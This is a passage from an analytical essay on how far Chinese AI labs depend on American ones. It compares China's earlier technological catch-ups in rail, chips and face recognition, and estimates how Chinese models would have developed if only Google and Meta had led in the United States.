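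The two causes also reinforce each other. A lab that can afford only one large training run has good reason to let a richer rival find out whether a new approach works. Chinese labs have been most original in network design, where they can test ideas cheaply in small models. They were slower to commit to very large models and long reasoning, which are expensive to try. Epoch points out that scarcity can also encourage risky ideas, but its main example is methods that save compute. If scarcity causes much of the waiting, plentiful chips would gradually reduce the waiting too. Tang seems to blame both causes, since he said in October 2026 that China needed better chips and more breakthroughs of its own.

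No American pause has lasted long enough to show how Chinese labs would progress without new American results. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that this question matters for proposals to slow American development. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from domestic chips, people and data, and those that depend on the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, returning researchers and other routes. A pause would leave the domestic part intact but give Chinese labs fewer new American results to learn from. In *America First*, mtslive similarly thinks that slowing American labs would probably slow open models elsewhere.

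On the evidence so far, a lack of chips is the main reason Chinese labs have not overtaken American ones, and American demonstrations help explain why Chinese labs are only months behind. With plentiful chips, Chinese labs would probably cut the lag to a few months and lead in some areas. If American labs stopped for a year or more, Chinese labs would probably pass them, but more slowly than they caught up.

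## What do China's earlier technological catch-ups suggest?

Chinese organisations had set out to match many foreign technologies before large language models, and their record offers another way to judge the AI case. This method, called reference-class reasoning, bases a forecast on how similar cases turned out. For example, someone can estimate how long a new railway will take from how long similar railways took, instead of adding up the engineers' estimates for each stage. The forecast depends on which cases count as similar. Solar panels, batteries and high-speed trains suggest that China catches up and then leads, while jet engines and advanced chips suggest that it can try for decades and still be behind.

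### Eight cases

| Technology | First foreign demonstration | How knowledge reached China | Chinese milestone | Years between | Did China later lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | US test, 1945 | Soviet training and equipment; scientists who had studied abroad | First test, 1964 | 19 | No |
| High-speed rail | Japan, 1964 | Licensed Japanese, European and Canadian trains | First 350 km/h line, 2008 | 44 | Yes, in scale and speed |
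| Telecoms equipment | French digital telephone exchange, 1970 | Joint ventures, imports and reverse engineering | Own large digital exchange, 1991 | 21 | Yes |
| Solar panels | US silicon cell, 1954 | Researchers trained in Australia; imported production lines | Largest producer, about 2008 | 54 | Yes |
| Batteries and electric cars | Sony's lithium-ion battery, 1991 | Licensed patents; manufacturing for foreign electronics companies | Largest maker of car batteries, 2017 | 26 | Yes |
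| Face recognition | AlexNet, Canada, 2012 | Published papers and code | Level with Facebook, 2014 | 2 | Yes, for a time |
| Airliner engines | US engines on the Boeing 747, 1970 | Purchased engines; joint ventures | Not at parity | Over 55 | No |
| Leading-edge chips | US integrated circuit, 1958 | Published science; imported tools; engineers from abroad | Not at parity | Over 65 | No |

In the six technologies where China reached the milestone, it took a median of about 24 years. Including engines and chips, where it has not, raises the median to 35 years. Large models took much less time. GLM-130B matched GPT-3 after 26 months, and only face recognition was as quick.

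The waits are not strictly comparable, because a first nuclear test is a different kind of milestone from becoming the largest producer of solar panels. The waits also include years when China was hardly trying. High-speed rail, for example, took 44 years from Japan's first line but only four from China's first major licences. Solar panels had few buyers anywhere until Germany began to subsidise them heavily in 2000, so much of that wait had little to do with how hard the panels were to make.

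China's nuclear programme shows how a country can benefit from knowing that a technology works, even without the design. The Soviet Union refused to supply a sample bomb in 1959 and withdrew its advisers the next year, but China tested its own atomic bomb in 1964. It tested a hydrogen bomb only 32 months later, whereas the United States had taken more than seven years between the two. American designs were secret, so Chinese physicists had to work out their own, but they knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible. France knew this too and still took eight and a half years, so that knowledge cannot fully explain China's speed.

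### High-speed rail: licences first, then domestic designs

China had designed its own high-speed train before it bought foreign ones. Caixin's *Railroaded into a Fast-Train Technology Trap* (2012) describes engineers testing the train, the China Star, in the north-east in 2003. But the government wanted a line from Beijing to Shanghai, and a railway ministry official, Zhang Shuguang, said that catching up alone might take more than a decade. He was defending the decision to buy abroad, so he had a reason to make domestic development sound slow.

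*Chinese High Speed Rail Leapfrog Development* (Barrett, 2014) describes the terms of the ministry's June 2004 tender for trains that could run at 200 km/h. Foreign bidders had to agree to teach a Chinese manufacturer the key technology, pass on later improvements and let the finished trains carry a Chinese brand. The ministry was the only customer in a huge market, so it could play the bidders off against each other. Siemens asked for 350 million yuan per train and another €390 million for the technology, and the ministry eliminated it. The next year Siemens returned with lower prices, agreed to a full technology transfer and won an order for 60 faster trains.

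The order from the Japanese company Kawasaki, also for 60 trains, in effect trained Chinese workers to build them. Three trains arrived complete, Chinese workers assembled six more, and a factory in Qingdao built the other 51 with the transferred technology. In August 2008 China opened a line between Beijing and Tianjin with a top speed of 350 km/h. That year two ministries also began a joint programme to develop Chinese trains. The World Bank's *China's High-Speed Rail Development* says the programme brought together 25 universities, 11 research institutes and more than 10,000 engineers and technicians.

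How much of the result was Chinese is still disputed. Kawasaki accused China of exporting designs it had licensed for domestic use only, and the ministry replied that Chinese engineers had changed the designs enough to make them their own. An Alstom executive estimated in 2010 that about 90% of the technology came from foreign partners. China presented the CRH380A as a domestic design, but experts cited in Knowledge at Wharton's *China's Awkward Quest for Bullet Train Technology* traced it to Kawasaki's train. Jia Limin, who led China's high-speed rail innovation programme, told Krystal Hu that China could have achieved nothing without its foreign partners, but that they had not shared any core technology.

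The transfer does seem to have encouraged further invention. In the LSE Business Review, the economists Yatang Lin, Yu Qin and Zhuan Xie reported that after 2004, patent applications rose by 42% in the cities and technical fields that received the foreign technology. The increase was still 20% after they excluded the train makers and their suppliers. These wider benefits appeared only in cities whose universities already did related research. Local governments were subsidising patent applications in those years, so the number of patents is weak evidence of their quality, but a subsidy alone would not explain why the increase was concentrated in these places.

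China took more than a decade to get from licensed high-speed trains to clear technical leadership. ITIF's *Heading Off Track* (2021) judged China's train maker, CRRC, less innovative than its European and Japanese rivals. ITIF, a Washington think tank, was arguing for restrictions on CRRC, and a newer Chinese train, the CR450, has since weakened its case. The CR450 is meant to carry passengers at 400 km/h and reached 453 km/h in tests, according to Xinhua's *China completes design finalization of world's fastest high-speed train* (2026). Xinhua also reports that China had 50,400 km of high-speed lines by the end of 2025, about 70% of the world's total.

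### Face recognition: published methods and local demand

Catching up in face recognition did not require licensing foreign technology, because AlexNet's developers at the University of Toronto published their method and code in 2012. Researchers everywhere began to apply deep neural networks to images. In March 2014 Facebook announced DeepFace, which was 97.35% accurate on a standard test of whether two photographs showed the same person. People scored about 97.5%. At the conference where Facebook presented its paper that June, Tang Xiao'ou's group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong reported 97.45%. Facebook had trained on 4.4 million photographs, and Tang's group on about 200,000 pictures of celebrities. The group passed 99% the same month.

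The two teams finished too close together for either to have copied the other, but both had followed AlexNet. The innovator hypothesis predicts such close timing among researchers who share the same published science, though the case also shows how much can depend on one earlier demonstration.

Tang then helped to found SenseTime, which competed with the start-ups Megvii and Yitu. All three had customers that few Western companies had, above all Chinese police forces with large camera networks. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that companies whose government contracts gave them access to more surveillance data went on to produce more commercial software as well. By November 2018, Chinese developers held the top five places in a US government test of face-recognition accuracy.

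That lead was in a narrow field, and some rivals chose not to compete. In 2020 IBM left the face recognition business, while Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police. Four Chinese researchers at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory made a broader contribution in December 2015, when they published ResNet. ResNet made very deep networks much easier to train by adding each layer's output to a running total, a method transformers later adopted. So even before large language models, researchers in China had changed the direction of AI worldwide, although they worked for an American company.

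### Chipmaking: known principles, missing tools

China made a simple integrated circuit in 1965, only seven years after the first American one. It then fell behind because leading chip technology kept advancing. Chipmakers print circuits by projecting patterns of light onto silicon, and finer patterns generally need light with a shorter wavelength. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres in older machines. Their machines produce this light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, and collect it with exceptionally smooth mirrors.

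The physics of extreme ultraviolet lithography is in textbooks, but only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines, and the Dutch government does not let it sell them to China. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, gets round this by exposing the same layer of a chip several times with older machines, which costs more and spoils more chips. In August 2023 Huawei put a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a phone, five years after Apple used one made by Taiwan's TSMC. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors* (2024) also estimated that China was about five years behind in mass production of the most advanced processors.

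Much of what China lacks is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing a job and can't easily write down. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip.

*Limited Catch-up in China's Semiconductor Industry* (Rho, Lee and Kim, 2015) explains why latecomers struggle in chipmaking. The technology changes often, yet each generation builds on skills from the last. Standard chips also sell in a single world market, with no cheap segment where a weaker company can survive while it learns. Chips designed for particular customers gave latecomers more opportunity, and SMIC moved towards them. Rho and colleagues expected China's growing market to press Western governments to relax their restrictions. The restrictions became much tighter instead,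 so a large market does not guarantee access to Western technology.

### What theories of catching up add

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in 1962 that backwardness has advantages. A latecomer can buy mature machinery without paying for the earlier versions. Later economists thought this argument too limited, because it explains how a country adopts old technology but not how it overtakes other countries.

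Lee and Lim (2001), in *Technological regimes, catching-up and leapfrogging*, found three patterns of catch-up in South Korean industries. Makers of personal computers and machine tools followed the leaders' technological path, makers of memory chips and cars skipped stages of it, and mobile-phone makers created their own by adopting the CDMA digital standard. Lee (2019), in *Economics of technological leapfrogging*, describes the risks of each. A company that follows the leaders starts with low productivity and has to sell at the cheap end of the market. One that skips a stage competes directly with the leaders, who may refuse to share what they know. One that creates its own path may lose money for years on a technology that is still unreliable.

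Alibaba followed an existing path when it adopted Llama's design. DeepSeek and Moonshot began in 2023, so they skipped the stage of building models like BERT. The Beijing institute BIGAI is trying to create a new path that avoids large language models, but so far the risks of that approach have been clearer than the rewards.

Keun Lee also describes a "catch-up paradox", in which a company that only imitates the leader always stays behind it. His evidence comes from three companies, including Huawei, that overtook older rivals. Huawei copied an imported telephone switch in 1991, sold equipment in rural areas that foreign companies neglected, and passed Ericsson's revenue in 2012. *Coevolution of Firms with Sectoral, Regional, and National Systems* (Lee, 2024) shows that Huawei's patents relied less on Ericsson's over time, and that Huawei was filing more patents than Ericsson by 2007. But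 all three companies succeeded, and without a comparison group of companies that developed their own technology and failed, the pattern shows only that independence accompanied success.

Other scholars think this kind of originality matters less. In *Run of the Red Queen* (2011), Dan Breznitz and Michael Murphree argued that China could prosper by staying just behind the frontier and excelling at the later stages of innovation, such as redesigning products and making them cheaply. Li and Lazonick use the term "indigenous innovation" for improvements that build on foreign knowledge and let a company compete worldwide. Moonshot's work scaling up the Muon optimiser fits both descriptions.

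Jeffrey Ding, who co-wrote the survey of China's early large models, thinks this debate pays too much attention to companies at the frontier. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), he argues that national power depends more on how widely a country uses new technology, and that China is much weaker at this than at inventing. Luong is more optimistic. In *Two Loops* (2026), she argues that free models let factories adopt AI cheaply and that their use then produces data for better models. Developers had made more than 100,000 adaptations of Qwen by March 2026, but many were made outside China, and the figure doesn't show how many factories use them. Even if Ding is right, slow adoption would do more to limit what China gains from AI than to slow its labs in matching American models.

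### What makes a catch-up fast

The cases suggest that a published method helps most. Face recognition had one, and China caught up in two years. A product that engineers can buy and take apart also helps, as Huawei found, but only if they can learn from it how to make their own. They can't learn this from a jet engine. Some of its turbine blades work in gas hotter than their melting point because manufacturers grow each blade as a single metal crystal with cooling channels inside, and measuring a blade doesn't teach engineers how to cast one reliably.

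Large language models are closer to face recognition in this respect, because most of the early methods were public. Open weights don't show how a developer trained the model, just as a turbine blade doesn't show how it was made, but weights are easy to copy exactly. The tacit skill needed seems easier to acquire than in chipmaking, since DeepSeek's home-grown team had a competitive model within two years.

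Government demand helped China catch up in high-speed rail, telecoms and face recognition. In high-speed rail, it also gave China bargaining power over foreign suppliers. *Industrial catch-up in China* (Lee, Gao and Li, 2017) describes this bargaining power as the main difference between China and other latecomers. Neither government demand nor bargaining power has mattered as much for language models. Most of the leading Chinese labs depend on private money, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so Beijing cannot demand their technology in exchange for access to Chinese customers.

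Large-scale manufacturing better explains why China came to lead in solar panels and batteries than how fast it caught up. Solar panels became much cheaper as output grew, and Chinese companies expanded more aggressively than anyone else. Liang Wenfeng expects something similar in AI. According to ChinaTalk, he told investors that America would keep its lead in ability for now while China pushed down prices. That is plausible for running models, where cost matters a great deal. But a cheaper solar panel is often the better product, while a customer with a hard problem may pay ten times as much for a model that can solve it.

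Language models also depend on chips, the technology China has had the most trouble with. The cases therefore suggest that the lag will be much shorter than the table's median, and that hardware is the most likely reason it would grow. A lag of four to eight months fits this prediction, but the prediction is based mainly on the resemblance between language models and one case, face recognition.

### What the cases cannot show

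The table includes only catch-ups, so every case begins with a foreign demonstration. It can show how fast China follows, but not how often China would have gone first. China has sometimes gone first, as when its scientists discovered the malaria drug artemisinin in the early 1970s and when it launched the first satellite for quantum communication in 2016. In both cases the state had chosen the goal. A fair estimate of how often China leads would also have to count the inventions that nobody in China pursued, which no one has listed.

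Most of the cases also began when China was much poorer. In 1964 it could not have built a high-speed railway even with Japan's example. By 2020 it had rich technology companies and thousands of AI researchers, so the older cases probably understate what it could now do alone.

The cases also cannot show how much any one demonstration mattered. France opened its own high-speed line in 1981, 17 years after Japan and 23 years before China began buying trains on a large scale. Without Japan's line, France might have built its own later, but China would probably still have had a working example in time. A latecomer that starts decades after the first pioneer can usually learn from several. Chinese labs started within months of GPT-3, when there was no second example to learn from, so the absence of GPT-3 would have affected them more.

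## What would China have built if only Google and Meta had led in the United States?

If OpenAI and Anthropic had never existed, Chinese labs could still have learned from Google and Meta. How much later they would have built large language models would have depended on when another lab made the same discoveries, what it published, and whether anything set off a rush like the one after ChatGPT.

### Did American labs start the race?

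In November 2024 the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that China was not racing to build AGI, and that Americans who raced to beat it risked "creating the very race you claimed you were trying to avoid" (reposted in Larks, 2024, *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*). Gwern relied on the physicist Stephen Hsu, who had reported "quiet confidence" in China, and took this to mean that Chinese leaders were content to let Americans go first. Hsu then clarified that the Chinese government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier, and that they do pursue breakthroughs that look like obvious wins. So China did care about AGI, though it may still have needed someone else to show that AGI was an obvious win.

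A Chinese AI researcher told the journalist Karen Hao for her book *Empire of AI* (2025) that what OpenAI did "never could have happened anywhere but Silicon Valley". He thought no Chinese team would have received $1 billion for a technology without a clear idea of what it would be good for. Hao concluded that even in Silicon Valley, other companies did not spend without limit on scaling until they had seen ChatGPT.

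The World Economic Forum (2025) published the opposite view, questioning the common belief that Chinese AI would struggle without advanced chips, foreign investment or open research. Its evidence includes China's AI patent applications, which were four times America's by 2022, and DeepSeek-V3's strong scores. But patent counts are a poor measure of quality, and DeepSeek built V3 two years after ChatGPT, so V3's success cannot show what would have happened without OpenAI.

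Others think OpenAI made large language models arrive sooner but did not change the direction of the field. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Ben Cottier that somebody else "would have inevitably reached the same scale" as GPT-3, though she could not guess when. Cottier's estimate of a six-month delay is the most careful attempt to quantify this view.

### The same dispute in the debate over slowing down

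The disagreement now matters in practice because some people want American labs to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, then agreeing limits among companies in democracies, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. He still defended building AI, arguing that holding back deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The Chinese news site 观察者网 reports in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026) that he wanted any near-term slowdown to protect the lead of the United States and its allies.

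Yet Amodei's company, Anthropic, also stresses how much Chinese labs depend on American ones. Chhabra (2025), its head of national security policy, told a US Senate committee that Chinese labs "freeload off of American frontier AI labs' investment and innovation". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, the company thinks Chinese labs stay close to the frontier by distilling American models and getting American chips through smuggling and foreign data centres. Anthropic urges democracies "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up".

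If Chinese progress depends that heavily on American models, slowing the American labs should slow the Chinese ones too. mtslive points out this tension and suggests the United States might not need a treaty with China. American labs could also delay releases while continuing their research, which would give Chinese labs less to learn from. The essay describes this as speculation.

Even if Chinese labs depend on American ones, they could still catch up if the American labs stopped advancing. Suppose Chinese models are 8 points behind on Epoch AI's index and, without new American results, would improve at half the recent American pace of 14 points a year. They would close the gap in about 14 months. At a quarter of the American pace, they would need more than two years.

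Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued more narrowly in November 2025 that safety rules would barely slow American labs. He estimated that the required testing would cost about $25 million, while training GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* replied that such rules burden a company beyond their direct cost. It also called Alexander's assumption that China is content to be a fast follower "awfully load bearing".

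American politicians have mostly sided against a pause. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports that the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. Chinese experts told Qi, who writes for the state-run *Global Times*, that both American camps want to contain China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry also rejected Amodei's essay, in which he had asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips. These statements are poor evidence about the past because everyone making them had already seen ChatGPT and had a current policy to defend.

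### How Cottier estimated the delay

Rethink Priorities estimated that the delay would have been about six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months, if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws.

Cottier began by asking when researchers should have expected a model that used as much training compute as GPT-3. He made three estimates:

- Average growth in training compute, extrapolated along several trend lines, pointed to June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3.
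- Individual language models often used about ten times as much compute as the trend, which pointed to July 2020, two months after GPT-3.
- A researcher at an AI safety lab thought GPT-3 had probably pushed other labs forward by about a year, which pointed to May 2021.

He gave these estimates weights of 30%, 50% and 20%, so GPT-3 came early by

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months.

One of the trend lines predicted October 2026, and leaving it out would lower the total to about nine months. Cottier then cut his estimate to six months, partly because Turc had not found GPT-3's scale surprising and partly because interest in large language models had been growing since 2018. He chose a wide interval because he knew almost nothing about Google's and DeepMind's plans at the time.

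The six-month estimate is therefore partly calculation and partly judgement. Cottier made it for a scenario in which OpenAI kept two papers to itself, whereas in the Google-and-Meta baseline OpenAI never existed. Other labs would then have had no GPT-2 to learn from either, and Nvidia based its influential Megatron software heavily on GPT-2's design. The delay in the baseline would probably be longer than six months.

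### Moving the first Chinese response

CPM, the first Chinese model built in response to GPT-3, came out in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3. If Chinese labs had needed an American example and had reacted to a later one just as quickly, then

date of first Chinese model = May 2020 + rival's delay + publication hold + 7 months.

The publication hold is the time a lab withholds a finished result beyond what it needs to write the paper. Rethink Priorities estimated that DeepMind held back its Gopher paper for nine months. If a rival had matched GPT-3 in November 2020 and held its paper equally long, it would have published in August 2021, and the Chinese response would have come in March 2022.

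| Assumption | Rival's delay | Hold | Chinese reaction | First Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | None | None | 7 months | December 2020 |
| A rival was almost ready | 1 month | None | 7 months | January 2021 |
| Cottier's best guess | 6 months | None | 7 months | June 2021 |
| Best guess, with a hold as long as GPT-3's | 6 months | 4 months | 7 months | October 2021 |
| Best guess, with a hold as long as Gopher's | 6 months | 9 months | 7 months | March 2022 |
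| The same, with a slower Chinese reaction | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months | August 2022 |
| A slow rival, with a hold as long as Gopher's | 18 months | 9 months | 7 months | March 2023 |

The hold affects the estimate more than Cottier's best guess for the delay does. But adding the two may count some of the wait twice, because Cottier based his trends on models' publication dates, which already include ordinary holds. In that case, March 2022 would be too late. It would be too early if the rival had needed several months to write its paper, as DeepMind did.

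The calculation also assumes that Chinese labs would have done nothing until an American lab published. Tang Jie said that in 2018 he had thought of training a model on all the world's data, so BAAI might have built something like CPM unprompted. In the meantime, Chinese labs would probably have kept following Google, with larger versions of ERNIE and mixture-of-experts models that developers fine-tuned for each task.

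### What Gopher owed to OpenAI

DeepMind's Gopher, ready in December 2020, is the best evidence that another lab was close behind OpenAI, but it was not an independent discovery.

Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on the project, moved to DeepMind from OpenAI's safety team in October 2019. Hao reports that Irving brought a memo arguing for larger language models. Irving told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up soon after he arrived, before GPT-3 was public, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". The Gopher paper also says that GPT-3 inspired the work. So OpenAI influenced Gopher through a former employee as well as through its published results.

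Cottier guessed that GPT-3 had sped up DeepMind's work by about six months. By that estimate, DeepMind would have finished Gopher in June 2021 without GPT-3. DeepMind published Gopher a year after training it, so with the same delay the paper would have appeared in June 2022 and the Chinese response in January 2023, ten months later than in the main illustration. If Irving had never worked at OpenAI, DeepMind might have started even later, unless he or someone else had made the same case inside Google.

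Without DeepMind, the next candidate is PaLM, a better model than GPT-3 that Google published in April 2022. If GPT-3 sped up PaLM by six months too, Google would have published PaLM in October 2022 without it, and a Chinese response would have followed in May 2023. Microsoft might have been quicker, since it held the record for the largest published language model just before GPT-3.

### What Google would have published

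Google published its methods freely but rarely let the public use its best language models. In January 2020 it described a chatbot called Meena, which it had trained with about a third of GPT-3's compute, but it did not release it. It announced a more capable chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021 and let only a limited number of people try it, starting in August 2022.

The lack of a chatbot to try would have mattered less to Chinese researchers than to the public, because Chinese labs could already follow Google's work from its papers. Baidu responded to Google's BERT paper within six months, and BAAI announced a model slightly larger than the Switch Transformer five months after Google described it.

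But a paper attracts much less attention than a model people can use. Cottier found that Google searches for GPT-3 stayed low for more than six weeks after OpenAI published the paper, then rose sharply in July 2020, when people with early access shared examples of it writing code. China had the highest share of such searches of any region, about three times that of second-placed South Korea. The Chinese government blocks Google, so these searchers were unusual, but they probably included many programmers and researchers. Tang's team started Wu Dao less than three months later. A Google model that nobody outside the company could try would have been less persuasive to funders.

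On the other hand, Google might have kept publishing its research longer. In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff to share papers only after the company had turned the research into products, the *Washington Post* reported. Without competition from OpenAI, Google would have had less reason to become secretive, and Chinese labs might have learned more from its papers in 2023 and 2024 than they did.

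### Would Meta have released open weights?

Meta would probably have released some language models, but they would have been smaller than Llama and come out later. According to Hao, Meta's researchers asked for the resources to build a similar model after GPT-3 came out, but the company's leaders weren't interested. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, doubted that scaling alone would lead to real advances. The researchers gathered computing power where they could and built OPT, their GPT-3 replica, with a core team of 11 people.

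In the baseline, Meta's researchers would have had no GPT-3 to replicate, and its leaders would not have regretted missing the chance to build something like ChatGPT. Meta might have copied PaLM instead, but Google's paper would not have come out before April 2022, so an open-weight Meta model would probably not have appeared before 2023. The delay would have hurt mainly the smaller Chinese developers, since the leading Chinese labs trained their own models.

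### Would there have been a chatbot boom?

Chatbots were already spreading before ChatGPT. Two researchers behind Google's LaMDA language model left the company in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022. The following month, MiniMax released Glow, a Chinese app for talking to invented characters. Both companies could have existed if only Google and Meta had led, and either could have shown investors that people wanted to talk to language models.

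Neither app started a boom in the short time before ChatGPT appeared. Both were mainly for entertainment, whereas ChatGPT could help with homework, programming and office work. OpenAI's preference training did much to make it useful. DeepMind had trained Sparrow in a similar way but did not release it.

Large companies also had a reputation to protect. Meta withdrew its science model Galactica in November 2022, after three days, because users showed that it made up facts. OpenAI could take more risks than Meta or Google, and Hao has reported that it hurried to release ChatGPT partly because of rumours that Anthropic was preparing a chatbot. Anthropic had a version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, so apart from this possible pressure on OpenAI, it had little influence on the Chinese rush. It mattered more later, when Chinese labs trained agents on Claude's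 outputs.

Models were getting better and cheaper, so someone would probably have released a popular general chatbot eventually, perhaps one to two years later than ChatGPT actually appeared. For China, this delay would have mattered more than the delay to GPT-3, because most of the start-ups, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, began in the months after ChatGPT.

### Could a Chinese lab have gone first?

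*The State of Chinese AI*, which Gwern wrote in November 2024, considered this unlikely. It described Chinese labs as "chasing Western taillights because that's derisked and requires no leaps of faith". Gwern blamed incentives rather than talent, noting that investors can hold Chinese founders personally liable when a start-up fails, and expected Chinese labs to remain about six months behind even if the United States dropped its sanctions.

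Gwern's forecast has held up fairly well, though it was more accurate about who would lead than about whether Chinese labs could produce work worth imitating. Eighteen months later, the best models for hard tasks and the largest data centres were still American, and the lag was close to what Gwern expected. But when Gwern asked where China's own breakthroughs were, DeepSeek had already published latent attention six months earlier. Two months after Gwern asked, DeepSeek released R1, and researchers around the world hurried to replicate it.

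Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei could all have afforded to build the first GPT-3. Rethink Priorities estimated that its final training run cost about $12 million and the whole project about $49 million, far less than the $1 billion or more that the researcher who spoke to Hao had in mind.

Chinese developers lacked a reason to believe that a much larger model would be much more useful. Baidu's researchers published early evidence of scaling laws in 2017, but Baidu did not act on it. OpenAI's leaders were unusually willing to bet on scale. A Chinese lab might have made the same bet by 2022, as training became cheaper, but Google or DeepMind would probably have done so first.

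A Chinese developer would have been more likely to come first at later stages of AI development. By 2024, DeepSeek had most of what it needed to build a reasoning model, and Google had not yet combined its own research into one. But without ChatGPT, DeepSeek might not have existed by then.

### Would the delay have lasted?

A lab that discovered scaling late could have scaled up faster and made up some of the delay. Rethink Priorities estimated that Meta trained OPT in 2022 for about $1.7 million, a seventh of what GPT-3's final run had cost, largely because Nvidia's newer chips were much more efficient. If cheaper chips and accumulated research had removed a third of the remaining delay each year, a 15-month delay in March 2022 would have shrunk to less than seven months by March 2024.

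Defenders of OpenAI's early work sometimes use this argument to claim that starting early made little difference to when the world reaches AGI. The strongest objection is that OpenAI's success also paid for much of the later progress. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15 billion in the year to January 2023 to $47.5 billion the following year, as companies bought chips for models like ChatGPT. By July 2026, roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Without the boom, chipmakers would have built fewer factories, investors would have funded fewer labs, and fewer students would have chosen the field.

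Chip design would have slowed less at first, because Nvidia announced the H100 eight months before ChatGPT came out. Training would have kept getting cheaper for a few years, but nobody would have had clusters as large as those of 2025 and 2026.

The effect on China is harder to judge. Chinese labs would have had less money, but they might have had easier access to chips. The United States would probably still have restricted chip exports in October 2022, since it did so a month before ChatGPT's release. It might not have tightened the rules a year later if language models had seemed less important and Anthropic had not existed to campaign for stricter controls. Other companies also promoted the idea of a race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 in which the data company Scale AI told President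 Trump that America "Must Win the AI War".

Some delays could also have added up. The baseline removes GPT-3, ChatGPT and o1, each of which encouraged Chinese labs to spend on something they had not fully pursued. Cheaper chips might have made up for the loss of GPT-3 by 2024, but by then Chinese labs would have been waiting for somebody to build a popular chatbot.

### Three possible histories

Each scenario combines the assumptions differently. The dates are rough judgements, and the last column compares the scenario's best Chinese models of December 2026 with models that Chinese labs actually built.

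| Scenario | What it assumes | First Chinese model like GPT-3 | Chinese chatbot boom | Chinese models in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick substitute | Google has DeepMind, publishes promptly and soon faces a popular chatbot from a start-up | Mid-2021 | Late 2023 | Like those of early 2026 |
| Slow substitute | Google has DeepMind but publishes late, and large companies keep their chatbots private | 2022 | 2024 | Like those of 2025 |
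| No boom | Google lacks DeepMind, and no general chatbot becomes popular for years | 2023 | 2026 or later | Like those of 2023 |

Most plausibly, a substitute for OpenAI would have emerged slowly. Google had strong chatbots by 2021 but chose not to release them, which makes a quick substitute less likely. For the boom never to have come, every start-up would have had to fail where OpenAI succeeded, even as training became much cheaper.

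If only Google and Meta had led in the United States, Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and the state-backed laboratories would have led Chinese AI for longer. Zhipu and MiniMax would probably still have existed, since they started before ChatGPT, but would have struggled to raise as much money. Liang had his own chips, so he could have started DeepSeek whenever he became convinced it was worth doing. Moonshot, which depended on a brief rush of investment, might never have started.

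Chinese labs would not necessarily have been further behind the Americans, because Google and Meta would have advanced more slowly too. If Google had also kept publishing its methods, the gap might even have been smaller.
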